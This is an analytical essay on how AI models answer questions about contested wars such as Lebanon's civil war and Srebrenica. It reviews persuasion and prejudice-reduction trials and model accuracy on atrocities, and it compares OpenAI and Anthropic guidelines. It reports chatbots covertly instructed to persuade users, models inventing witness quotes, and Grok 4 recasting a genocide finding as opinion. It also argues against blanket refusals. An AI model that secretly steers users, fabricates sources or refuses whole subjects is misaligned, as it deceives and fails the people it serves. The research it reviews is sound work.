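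Even if the change was real, these broadcasts would not be a good model for an assistant. The same government programme rewrote the history of ethnicity and the genocide in school textbooks and made it illegal to mention ethnicity in public discourse. An operator that judged an assistant only by how users felt about the other group could reward the same approach. An answer that left out a massacre might well make users friendlier, but it would fail the people whose relatives died in it.

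### What happens when people leave Facebook

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Facebook users who deactivated their accounts for a week reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than users who stayed on, according to Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021) in *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*. The study took place around the commemoration of the 1995 Srebrenica killings, which international courts have ruled a genocide. Its result ran against the expectation that less social media would mean less hostility, which Facebook's failures to moderate hate speech in Myanmar and Ethiopia had helped create.

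This result came from people whose offline contacts were mostly from their own ethnic group. For them, a week without Facebook may have meant a week of hearing about the war mainly from their own side. But *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes. The effect again depended on how mixed people's offline networks were, but only among participants studied in 2021. The role of offline contacts is therefore plausible but far from certain.

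*Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) uses evidence from Myanmar to question explanations that blame social media alone. The lesson for assistants is to consider what people would otherwise hear. An imperfect but broader account might improve on what a Lebanese user hears at home, but the same answer could be worse than what students hear in a mixed university class with a good teacher.

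### How much a chatbot can change a mind

AI models are now better than expert humans at changing opinions in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The models moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

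The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, and debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

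Among people who returned five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The numbers also may not apply to communal history, because most people care less about British policy proposals than about the deaths of their relatives. But the finding about false claims is a warning for anyone who wants an assistant to give long, detailed answers about a war, since longer answers contain more claims to check and operators cannot count on users to catch the errors.

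Most people do not open an assistant to have a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that these shifts would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote.

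About 40% of the people in the hidden persuasion group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more of the arguments but did not change their minds more. Users in this group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

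This is reassuring about an assistant that slips politics into conversations about other things, but less so about a user who asks who started the war in Lebanon, because that user has already raised the subject. In a smaller, more relevant test in the third week of the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to give either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slant on the topic of the conversation can have a noticeable effect without an open attempt to persuade.

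The issues were American, though, and few people had firm opinions on basic income. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. In their main experiment, they also had the chatbot argue against what users believed. An assistant in a divided society may be more likely to confirm the narrative a user grew up with, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would harden the user's views.

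### Chatbots that try to reduce prejudice

Factual answers can weaken false beliefs about another group, even beliefs deeply rooted in religious and ethnic identity. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one such theory. Participants described the belief and their evidence in their own words. Some then discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which had instructions to debunk it. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell 13.1 points more than that of people who chatted about working from home. Telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory did much less, so the evidence seems to have mattered. About half the effect remained a month later.

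Attitudes towards Jews did not improve overall, but they improved by about 7 points among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view. The debunking was somewhat less effective for the most antisemitic participants. Communal narratives are harder to debunk than conspiracy theories, because a fact-checker may find nothing to correct in an account that is slanted only by what it leaves out.

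*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of conversation in Britain and Kenya. Among 554 British participants, a chatbot that corrected misconceptions had no clear effect on support for refugees, while a role-play that put the participant in a first-person story raised it by 9.7 percentage points. Among 250 Kenyans, the role-play raised support by 12.6 points and the corrections by 6.9. Neither approach changed people's general perceptions of refugees in either country. A further British experiment, with a two-week follow-up, found a weaker effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.070).

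The American trials point to modest effects. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI hold the kind of long, empathetic conversation that campaigners use on doorsteps. Among 1,108 adults, prejudice fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation immediately afterwards. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), 658 White Americans talked with GPT-4o about Latine immigrants. Talking about a shared American identity made participants less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group, but the paper also warns that how people categorise others can differ from how they act.

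All of these trials tried to improve attitudes towards a minority or newcomers, rather than between two communities that each have their own dead and their own version of the same war. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues came closer in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (2024). They brought 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras together online in groups of four. In most groups, a simple rule-based chatbot kept the discussion going with questions, such as what the merits of an idea were. They measured prejudice on a scale from 1 (accepting a member of the other group as a spouse) to 7 (wanting to exclude them from the country). The average fell from 3.04 to 2.78 in groups with the chatbot and rose from 2.50 to 3.00 in groups without it. Anxiety about contact also fell in the groups with the chatbot.

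These figures are less impressive than they look. The groups without a chatbot started out less prejudiced, so part of the difference could be scores drifting back towards the average. Only eight groups had no chatbot, and everyone in the study was a graduate who could hold a discussion in English. Participants talked to members of other ethnic groups about frozen state assets and informal settlements. The chatbot moderated the conversation and did not give its own account of anything. The result supports using AI to help people talk to one another, which is a different task from answering one person's question about the past.

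Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, also used AI between groups, with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. Language models and a method for finding statements that both sides supported helped them agree on joint demands to world leaders, with at least 84% approval from each side. But peacebuilders already want to find common ground, and the study did not test whether anyone's attitudes changed.

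An assistant could also speak for the other group. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese students a chatbot that presented views from an earlier discussion among Chinese students. A comparison group read the same material in a document. Attitudes improved in both groups, and the chatbot had no statistically significant advantage. Some students also relied on the chatbot for the Chinese students' point of view instead of trying to imagine it themselves. For a question about Lebanon, quoting people from several communities may therefore work about as well as having the assistant speak for one of them, and quotes are easier to check.

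No published trial seems to have given people in a divided society different AI answers about their own war and then measured their feelings towards the other side. The Lebanese massacre experiment comes closest, but it used fixed texts and measured how participants judged victimhood.

Most of these chatbots were also instructed to change attitudes, whereas someone who asks who started the war mainly wants an answer to that question. Secretly instructing an assistant to make that person friendlier to the other community would be covert persuasion, even if the cause is good, and users might sense it, as the American voters did. Rabb and colleagues suggest being open about a debunking chatbot's goals and instructions, partly so that people who believe in a conspiracy don't think the chatbot is part of it. An operator that wants its assistant to ease tensions could likewise say so on the page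 where people use it.

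## Separating what is established from what is disputed

A person who asks "Who started the war in Lebanon?" may want to know what happened, how many people suffered, who was responsible, what caused the war, what to call it, or what the victims are owed. Some of these questions have firm answers, and an assistant that treats the whole subject as a matter of opinion will withhold facts that hardly anyone denies. Others are disputed, and treating them as settled means presenting one community's theory of the war as fact.

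An established finding is a claim about the past that independent evidence supports strongly enough for an assistant to state it without attribution. An attributed account is a claim that the assistant reports as the view of a named group, author or institution. A claim that the evidence contradicts is neither, and an assistant that mentions one should also correct it.

### Six parts of one question

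The first step is to break the question into claims that could be true or false independently of each other. Each claim then goes into one of six categories, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Part | What can settle it | When to state it outright |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Documents from the time, physical remains, witnesses from more than one side | Independent sources agree, or people admit something that hurts their own side |
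| How many suffered | Lists of names, exhumations, registers, population statistics | A careful count exists; give a range if careful counts differ |
| Who was responsible | Orders, intercepted messages, confessions, cross-examined testimony | The evidence reaches the person or organisation named, and not just their community |
| What caused it | Timelines, records of decisions, comparison of rival explanations | Documents show a direct link; otherwise state the events and attribute the ranking of causes |
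| What to call it | A definition, applied to established facts | The facts clearly fit, and the same word would apply with the groups reversed |
| What is owed | Laws, judgments, promises, records of payment | Only for what a law requires or someone has promised or paid; attribute moral claims |

The order matters because, for instance, nobody can decide whether a killing was a massacre without knowing whether the victims could defend themselves. The independence of sources also matters, because ten web pages that copied a figure from one newspaper amount to one source, even though a search tool will return ten results.

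### What happened at Ain el-Rummaneh

The outline of the two attacks on 13 April 1975 is established. The first killed at least one person near a church in Ain el-Rummaneh, a mainly Christian district of Beirut, where Pierre Gemayel, leader of the Phalangists (also called the Kataeb), attended a ceremony that day. Later, Phalangists fired on a bus carrying Palestinians and killed at least 20 people, according to Brynen's *Sanctuary and Survival* (1990), Picard's *La guerre civile au Liban* (2012) and AP's *50 years after Lebanon's civil war began* (2025). Selim Sayegh, a Kataeb member of parliament, did not deny the shooting to AP. He said the men at the checkpoint fired because they saw weapons on the bus and took it for a second wave of the morning's attack.

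The details vary. Three other accounts are *بوسطة عين الرمانة* (2025), a leaflet about the bus from Nabu Museum, where the bus is now displayed; *April 13 (1)*, an article on the news site This is Beirut; and an online timeline by the American University of Beirut Libraries.

| Account | Deaths near the church | Deaths in the bus attack | People on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynen | 3 | 27 | Palestinians and Lebanese |
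| Picard | 4 | 27 | Palestinians and Lebanese close to an armed Palestinian faction |
| AP | 1 | 22 | Students and militants |
| Nabu Museum | 1 | 22, including passers-by | Palestinian guerrillas |
| This is Beirut | 1 | 20 | Nearly 30 armed Palestinians |
| AUB Libraries | Not given | 27 | Lebanese and Palestinian civilians |

The figure of 27 deaths appears three times, always with 19 wounded, but all three may repeat a single count. Picard takes it from two earlier books. The dead and wounded would add up to 46 people, but Mohammad Othman, who survived the attack, told AP that 33 people had packed into the bus. AP reports that ten others survived, which fits 22 deaths exactly. Othman was recalling the day 50 years later, so his account doesn't settle the matter, but 46 is too many unless the count includes people outside the bus. An assistant should be no more precise than "between 20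 and 27, depending on the source."

Accounts also differ on the sequence of events. *This is Beirut* puts the bus attack less than an hour after the church shooting, while Picard puts it in the evening. Brynen says the bus was going from the Tel al-Zaatar refugee camp to Sabra, another camp, but Othman says it was returning to Tel al-Zaatar. Accounts of how the morning began differ as well. Brynen and the Nabu Museum describe an earlier quarrel between local men and a member of a Palestinian armed group, and the museum adds that he was wounded. *This is Beirut* describes the men who provoked the gunfight at the church as "allegedly Palestinians", while Brynen calls them unknown and Picard unidentified. An assistant should also call them unidentified, and can add that some Lebanese believe they were Palestinian.

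"The passengers were armed" needs splitting into smaller claims. Othman says some passengers had guns from the parade but couldn't draw them quickly in the crowd. This is strong evidence of weapons on board, because it comes from a victim and helps the other side's case. The claim that passengers fired first is much weaker. Brynen attributes it to the Phalangists and notes that most accounts from the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the umbrella body for Palestinian armed groups, describe the passengers as civilians. An official of one of those groups told him the passengers were members. But membership doesn't show that someone was fighting, and the dead included a nine-year-old boy.

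Many Lebanese also believe that one side planned the day. In one version, Palestinians tried to assassinate Gemayel, and in the other, the Phalangists laid an ambush to start a wider war. The journalist Marwan Chahine told AP that he thinks both are wrong. He found that Gemayel had already left the church when the bodyguard was shot, and he blames the bus attack on trigger-happy young men at a checkpoint. His book on that day is more than 550 pages long, according to Agenda Culturel's *Prix France-Liban 2024 attribué à Marwan Chahine* (2024), so his view deserves more weight than a party's version. It should still be attributed to him, partly because the record is so thin. L'Orient Today's *The cinematic trial of April 13 1975* describes the attack as never truly documented, although many Lebanese picture it from family stories and fiction.

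An assistant can also lose an established fact by copying a source's passive voice. The Nabu Museum's English leaflet reads "Gunfire was opened on it", without naming who fired. A model that summarised only this leaflet could describe the attack accurately but leave out that the Phalangists fired.

### Why "who started it" depends on the starting date

Establishing who fired on the bus doesn't establish who started the war. Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that many Lebanese commemorate 13 April as the beginning, although historians may dispute the date. Ghanem (2019), in *The 1975 Lebanese Civil War(s)*, examined how Lebanese scholars explain the war's origin and found that their accounts all go further back. The choice of date largely decides who gets the blame:

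- **The power-sharing system.** Some accounts, often associated with Muslims, start with a political system that favoured Maronites, Lebanon's largest Christian community.
- **The Cairo Agreement of 1969.** It gave Palestinian fighters their own territory and legal autonomy in Lebanon. Accounts that start here, often associated with Maronites, blame the Palestinians and their Lebanese allies for weakening the state.
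- **The strikes of the early 1970s.** Left-wing scholars emphasise inequality and repression. They point to a strike at the Ghandour biscuit factory in 1972, when two people died after security forces intervened, and to the killing of the politician Maarouf Saad at a fishermen's protest in early 1975.
- **The clashes of May 1973.** Sayegh thinks war became inevitable when the army backed down from trying to take control of the Palestinian camps.

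Picard goes back to 1841 and 1860, when Druze killed nearly 11,000 Christians in Mount Lebanon. A fifth kind of explanation, the "war of others", mostly blames foreign powers. Ghanem argues that this explanation became popular after the war partly because it relieved Lebanese citizens of guilt.

An assistant can state outright that the Cairo Agreement, the strikes and the clashes happened, but it should attribute any claim that one of them was the real start of the conflict, even if the claim comes from a president. In 1976, President Elias Sarkis told Arab leaders that the conflict came from Palestinian fighters breaking agreements, not from social or political demands. His statement is evidence of what he thought or wanted others to think. Brynen considers Lebanon's internal problems the main driving force, though he thinks the Palestinian presence and regional politics also mattered.

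Claims about causes still need evidence. Palestinian leaders suspected that the bus attack was part of an American-linked plot against them, and Brynen thinks they may have exaggerated this. Without evidence of such a plot, listing it beside the Cairo Agreement as an equally good explanation would be false balance.

Responsibility for the shooting is a narrower question than the cause of the war. The gunmen were responsible for shooting the passengers, and it is fair to name their party. It has not been proven that a leader ordered the shooting. The evidence doesn't support the claim that "the Christians started it", because it implicates members of one party and not a religious community. The shooting in April 1975 also doesn't explain why the war lasted 15 years. Picard attributes its length to outside intervention and the greed of militia leaders as well as to the original quarrels.

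Accounts call the bus attack an incident, an ambush or a massacre. If "massacre" means killing many people who cannot effectively defend themselves, it fits, even though some passengers had guns. "Ambush" implies a plan, so it is better to attribute that word to a source. The same definition of "massacre" must apply to Damour, a Christian town that Palestinian and allied Lebanese fighters attacked in 1976. By Picard's figures, 584 people died there.

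As for what is owed, an assistant can say that Lebanon passed an amnesty law in 1991 and that a 2018 law recognised families' right to know what happened to missing relatives. It can also cite ICTJ's *Charting Decades of Violence in Lebanon*, which reports almost no official acknowledgement, reparation or accountability. Whether peace justified the amnesty is a moral question, and the assistant should attribute each answer to those who hold it.

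### How to report a disputed death toll

A useful death toll has a range, a source, a method, a date and a definition of who is counted. For the Lebanese war, Picard gives about 145,000 dead, citing the newspaper An-Nahar from March 1992 and a later report by a human rights group. AP gives about 150,000, and the Nabu Museum gives 170,000 to 200,000. The common phrase "at least 150,000" is too strong because it turns an estimate into a minimum. Estimates of the missing run from 2,000 to 17,000, and it is often unclear whether a death toll includes them. An assistant might write, "Estimates range from about 145,000, based on figures from the early 1990s, to 200,000, from a museum leaflet that doesn't explain the count."

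Sources sometimes give different figures because they count different things. On Black Saturday, 6 December 1975, gunmen at roadblocks in Beirut killed people because of their religion or nationality. Brynen reports 200 Muslim civilians killed, Picard reports 200 to 600 Palestinians and Lebanese Muslims abducted or executed, and AUB Libraries reports at least 300 Muslims and as many Christians murdered. Merging these into "200 to 600 dead" would hide a disagreement about whether Christians were also victims on that scale, which a Lebanese reader would probably notice first.

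Better methods can change a death toll greatly. Estimates of 200,000 or more dead were common during and after the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. Researchers in Sarajevo later compiled the victims' names and counted just under 100,000. Giving the lower figure isn't denial, since it rests on better evidence. The user can tell from a figure's date whether it comes from before or after such work.

A wide range can also mislead. When researchers asked ChatGPT in 2023 how many Jews were killed at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, in September 1941, it answered 30,000 to 60,000. The established figure is about 33,000, which the killers reported at the time. A range should reflect differences between serious counts, not a model's uncertainty about the number.

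### Should an assistant follow the courts?

"Follow the courts" is an attractive rule for an operator that doesn't want to judge history itself, and it works especially well for Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces captured the town in July 1995 and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court that tried individuals, found that this was genocide, and its appeals judges upheld the finding in 2004. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, reached the same conclusion in 2007. The evidence includes mass graves, DNA identifications of nearly 7,000 victims, intercepted messages and confessions by men who took part. An assistant should say outright that it was genocide, and keep saying so if the user objects.

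A model should also state exactly what the judges decided. The ICJ found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it. The court also did not find that the evidence established genocide elsewhere in Bosnia. The judgment therefore does not support the claim that "Serbia committed genocide in Bosnia", and it contradicts the claim that "Srebrenica was not genocide".

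Bloody Sunday shows how the rule can fail. On 30 January 1972, British paratroopers shot civil rights marchers in Derry, Northern Ireland, and killed 13 people. A wounded man died months later, so some counts give 14. Lord Widgery, England's most senior judge, investigated for the British government and reported within three months. He accepted that the soldiers had come under fire first, and strongly suspected that some of the dead or wounded had fired weapons or handled bombs. A second inquiry, under Lord Saville, began in 1998 and reported in 2010. It found that none of the people shot had posed a threat of causing death or serious injury, and that many soldiers had knowingly given false accounts. Prime Minister David Cameron apologised the same day.

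An assistant that followed the latest official finding would have cast suspicion on innocent people for 38 years. People had good reasons to doubt Widgery's report long before 2010. The government whose soldiers were accused had appointed him, he worked quickly, and many eyewitnesses contradicted him. In 1973 the local coroner called the killings "sheer unadulterated murder". An assistant should have attributed Widgery's conclusions to him and presented them alongside the witnesses' accounts.

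Saville's findings don't establish that every soldier was guilty of murder. In October 2025, a Belfast judge acquitted a former paratrooper, known as Soldier F, because the evidence fell short of the standard for a criminal conviction. The judge also condemned the paratroopers for shooting unarmed civilians. An assistant can therefore say that the shootings were unjustified, but not that Soldier F was a murderer.

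Critics also object that tribunals are selective. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted dozens of people over the genocide of the Tutsi but never indicted anyone from the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), the mainly Tutsi force that ended it and then governed the country. This selectivity doesn't weaken the evidence for the genocide, but it does mean that nobody should infer from the lack of RPF convictions that its troops committed no crimes, or compare two groups' guilt by counting convictions. Lebanese courts were also selective. In the 1990s, when Syria dominated the country, they jailed the Christian militia leader Samir Geagea for wartime killings while leaders of other militias sat in government.

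Most wrongs never reach a court. If an assistant could state only what judges had found, it would have almost nothing to say about the Lebanese war. To say more, it would have to rely on historians, witnesses and records such as ICTJ's *Lebanon's Legacy of Political Violence*, a survey of hundreds of incidents between 1975 and 2008. ICTJ says the survey is not comprehensive, so an event's absence from it does not prove that the event didn't happen.

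States can also write official histories to suit themselves. According to *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), Rwanda's government treats almost any mention of atrocities against Hutus as denial of the genocide against the Tutsi. In Bosnia, a Bosnian Serb government commission acknowledged in 2004 that Serb forces had killed thousands of Bosniaks at Srebrenica, but the Bosnian Serb parliament rejected the commission's report in 2018. Widgery's report also lost official backing, but in that case Saville had gathered new evidence, whereas the parliament had none that refuted the evidence from graves and DNA tests. Some governments also pass laws on what people may deny, which can restrict what an operator publishes.

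A better rule is to weigh a finding by the process that produced it. A finding deserves more weight if the investigators were independent of the accused, both sides could challenge the evidence, the judges published their reasons, and the result survived an appeal. The operator should record what question the court answered and check whether new evidence has appeared since. Under this rule, the Srebrenica judgments count as established findings, while Widgery's report never did. This rule is harder for operators to apply than "follow the courts", and they will probably need historians to help.

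### How accurately models have described atrocities

Ulloa and colleagues tested whether models repeat the claims of people who deny atrocities. They use "prosthetic denial" to mean AI erasing or distorting the memory of an atrocity. In November 2024 they put yes-or-no questions about four atrocities to five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each question in English and in a language relevant to the case, and compared the answers with a key written by experts.

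Of 370 answers, 37 were wrong. Only two errors concerned the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine, and five the Holocaust. But 20 of the 100 answers about the Khmer Rouge's killings in Cambodia were wrong, and 18 of these were in Khmer. Some blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide or presented the Khmer Rouge leaders as patriots. Mixtral often failed to produce a usable answer in Khmer and once replied only "Angkor Wat". When the researchers repeated the test in March 2025, 96% of the yes-or-no answers were the same.

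The answer key shows how difficult the sorting is even for experts. It answers "No" to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, but the same paper reports that the Cambodian tribunal found they did. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers used it for scoring, the Cambodian error count is unreliable. The key also answers "No" to whether Tutsis committed genocide against Hutus in eastern Zaire in 1996–97. No court has found that they did, but in 2010 UN investigators described attacks there that a court might classify as genocide if the evidence were proven. "No court has found this" would therefore be a safer answer.

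Another question was whether Théoneste Bagosora, often described as the mastermind of the Rwandan genocide, was convicted of conspiracy to commit genocide. Most answers were yes, which is wrong. He was convicted of genocide and crimes against humanity but not of conspiracy, and some people cite the lack of a conspiracy conviction to argue that nobody planned the genocide. If an assistant gets the verdict wrong, those people can easily correct it. It should state the verdict accurately and add that failing to prove a conspiracy in one trial doesn't prove that there was no plan.

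Yes-or-no answers also hide what a model knows and what it gets wrong. Gemini answered that the famine had affected Ukraine in the same way as other Soviet republics, then explained why Ukraine's situation was unique. It also put the Holodomor's death toll at more than 10 million by including territories outside present-day Ukraine, which the question had excluded. Scoring each claim separately would catch both mistakes.

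An earlier test produced much worse results. *High-Risk Memories* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) examined answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine that Bing Chat, Google Bard and ChatGPT gave in September 2023. The researchers asked each system 74 questions in each of English, Ukrainian and Russian, for a total of 666 answers. Even the best combination of system and language fully matched the experts' answers only about half the time.

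Accuracy was highest on general questions about the Holocaust, at around 70% for Bard and ChatGPT in English. It was lower for less famous events, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv, and generally lowest for atrocities against Ukrainians. ChatGPT got none of those questions fully right in Ukrainian. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented material, including quotes from witnesses who never existed. Bing Chat added moral language to more than 60% of its answers about atrocities against Ukrainians when asked in Ukrainian, and to none when asked in English.

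Newer models have replaced all of these systems, so the error rates are weak evidence of how accurate an assistant released in 2026 is. Both studies found more errors on less documented events, and that pattern is still a good guide to what to check first. A model that answers well about Auschwitz may still be unreliable about Damour or Black Saturday.

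## Choosing between a verdict, several accounts and a refusal

After sorting the claims in a question, an assistant still has to choose how to answer it. It can state a conclusion, set attributed accounts side by side, give a mixed answer that states the facts and attributes the interpretations, ask what the user means, or refuse. "Who started the war in Lebanon?" calls for the mixed answer, because serious sources agree on much of what happened in April 1975 but not on what caused the war. A slightly different question can call for a different kind of answer.

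### Five forms of answer

A direct statement fits when an established finding answers the whole question. One sentence naming the Phalangist gunmen is enough to answer "Who fired on the bus in Ain el-Rummaneh?", and describing what each community believes would suggest doubt where there is very little. But a mistaken verdict reaches every user at once. Verdicts also tend to go beyond their evidence, so that "Phalangists fired on the bus" becomes "the Phalangists started the war". Asking the question both ways can expose this. If a model agrees that the Phalangists started the war and, in a fresh conversation, agrees that the Palestinians did, neither verdict is reliable.

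Presenting attributed accounts side by side suits questions about what people believe and questions that evidence cannot decide, such as whether peace justified Lebanon's amnesty. The main danger is false balance. Readers easily assume that two accounts of similar length have similar support, and a note about the weight of evidence may not correct this. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel accepted or rejected various economic claims. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. They were worse than those who saw only the numbers at distinguishing claims that nearly all the experts accepted from claims that divided the panel.

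An assistant should leave out a baseless claim unless the user raises it or has probably heard it. Two other faults are easy to spot in an answer that gives several accounts: writing "some say" without naming anyone, and crediting an account to a whole religious community when many of its members reject it.

The mixed answer fits most broad questions about a conflict, but it is longer than a verdict and contains more claims to check. Separating fact from interpretation also takes judgement, and can introduce a slant that is hard to notice. For example, an answer might state the Cairo Agreement and the clashes of 1973 as facts, then add that "Muslims argue" the political system was unequal. Each sentence is defensible, but the answer presents the causes cited by one side as fact and those cited by the other as opinion.

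A clarifying question is worth asking when the possible readings of a user's question need different facts. "How many people died in the camp?" could refer to Tel al-Zaatar in 1976 or to Sabra and Shatila in 1982. "The war" is also ambiguous, since a Lebanese user today might mean the one between Israel and Hezbollah that began in October 2023. Still, it usually takes the user less effort if the assistant answers the more likely reading and mentions the other. "From whose point of view?" is a bad clarifying question because it invites people to ask for the version they already believe. An assistant is probably stalling if it offers a choice between sides instead of events, or asks a second question after the user has answered the first.

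Refusal has narrow uses. An assistant should refuse to say without evidence that a user's neighbour killed people at Damour, or to write a text urging revenge. Saying "I have no reliable source on this" about a killing in a small village is an answer, not a refusal. Refusing the whole subject is much harder to defend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, calls refusing to discuss a polarising event "itself a form of agenda" because it favours the status quo. In Lebanon, such a refusal would leave the user to rely on relatives and party television. Models also rarely refuse evenly, and a model that discusses one community's massacre but not another's has taken a side.

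OpenAI illustrates the point with a question about Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army killed protesters in 1989. It rejects both a reply that declines to answer and one that describes the square's monuments and parades without mentioning the killings. The second failure is harder to detect automatically. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked.

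### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) serves much the same purpose for the Claude models as the *Model Spec* does for OpenAI's. The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the October 2025 *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since revised.

| Matter | OpenAI's instructions | Anthropic's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Use evidence from reliable sources; avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view | Stay accurate and comprehensive on sensitive subjects; follow the evidence even against official bodies |
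| Disputed questions | Give the strongest arguments for each significant view, with attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence | Try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking |
| Moral questions | Give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental rights violations such as genocide | Generally avoid unsolicited political opinions |
| Sensitive topics | Never avoid one only because it is sensitive or controversial | Don't give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy |
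| Wording | Avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing a source | Prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible |
| Operators | May generally set a viewpoint | May switch off balance, for debate practice for example, but may not have Claude deceive users with false information |

The two sets of rules are similar, and both support the mixed answer. Anthropic's instruction to follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree would have helped with Widgery's report. OpenAI's rule on proportion is harder to apply in a divided society, because a claim can be widely accepted in one community with very little evidence behind it. Many Bosnian Serbs, for instance, reject the finding of genocide at Srebrenica. Operators can resolve this by judging factual claims on evidence alone and considering acceptance only when choosing which interpretations to include.

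OpenAI's list of question types also has a gap. It separates factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from moral ones, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but "Who started the war?" is partly factual and partly moral. A model that treats it as a moral question may decline to say who fired first.

Both companies have tested their models mainly against American politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI started with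 US English and reports early signs that the same faults appear in other regions. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that a grader would detect a slanted account of 1975. The test also leaves out answers that rely on web search, which many operators will use.

Anthropic's test sends the model two versions of a request from opposing viewpoints and compares the replies. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it. The test used 1,350 such pairs on 150 political topics, according to AINews' *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude’s political even-handedness*. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge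 conservative positions* interprets the effort as an adjustment to political demands in the United States. The constitution is less focused on the United States than the test, since Anthropic recognises there that what people consider appropriate varies between regions and cultures.

The American frame matters because the test is designed for disputes with two legitimate sides that deserve equal effort. That works for a dispute over a health law. It would also work for two essays blaming different Lebanese parties for the war, although Lebanon officially recognises 18 religious communities and few of its disputes have only two sides. It fails for a pair of requests to argue for and against the genocide finding at Srebrenica, because a model would score well by arguing both with equal conviction.

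Kryshtal (2026) argues in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* that balance can do harm once courts or overwhelming evidence have established responsibility. In one of his test conversations, a simulated user asked Grok 4 to make a summary of Srebrenica more neutral. The model changed the title to "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and moved the word "genocide" to a section on interpretations. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, according to Fortune (2025). The conversation is a single exchange from a larger study, but it shows that a model can do well on American partisan questions and still turn an established finding into an opinion. Kryshtal's criticism applies better to Anthropic's test than to its constitution, which calls for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking.

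### What aid agencies learned

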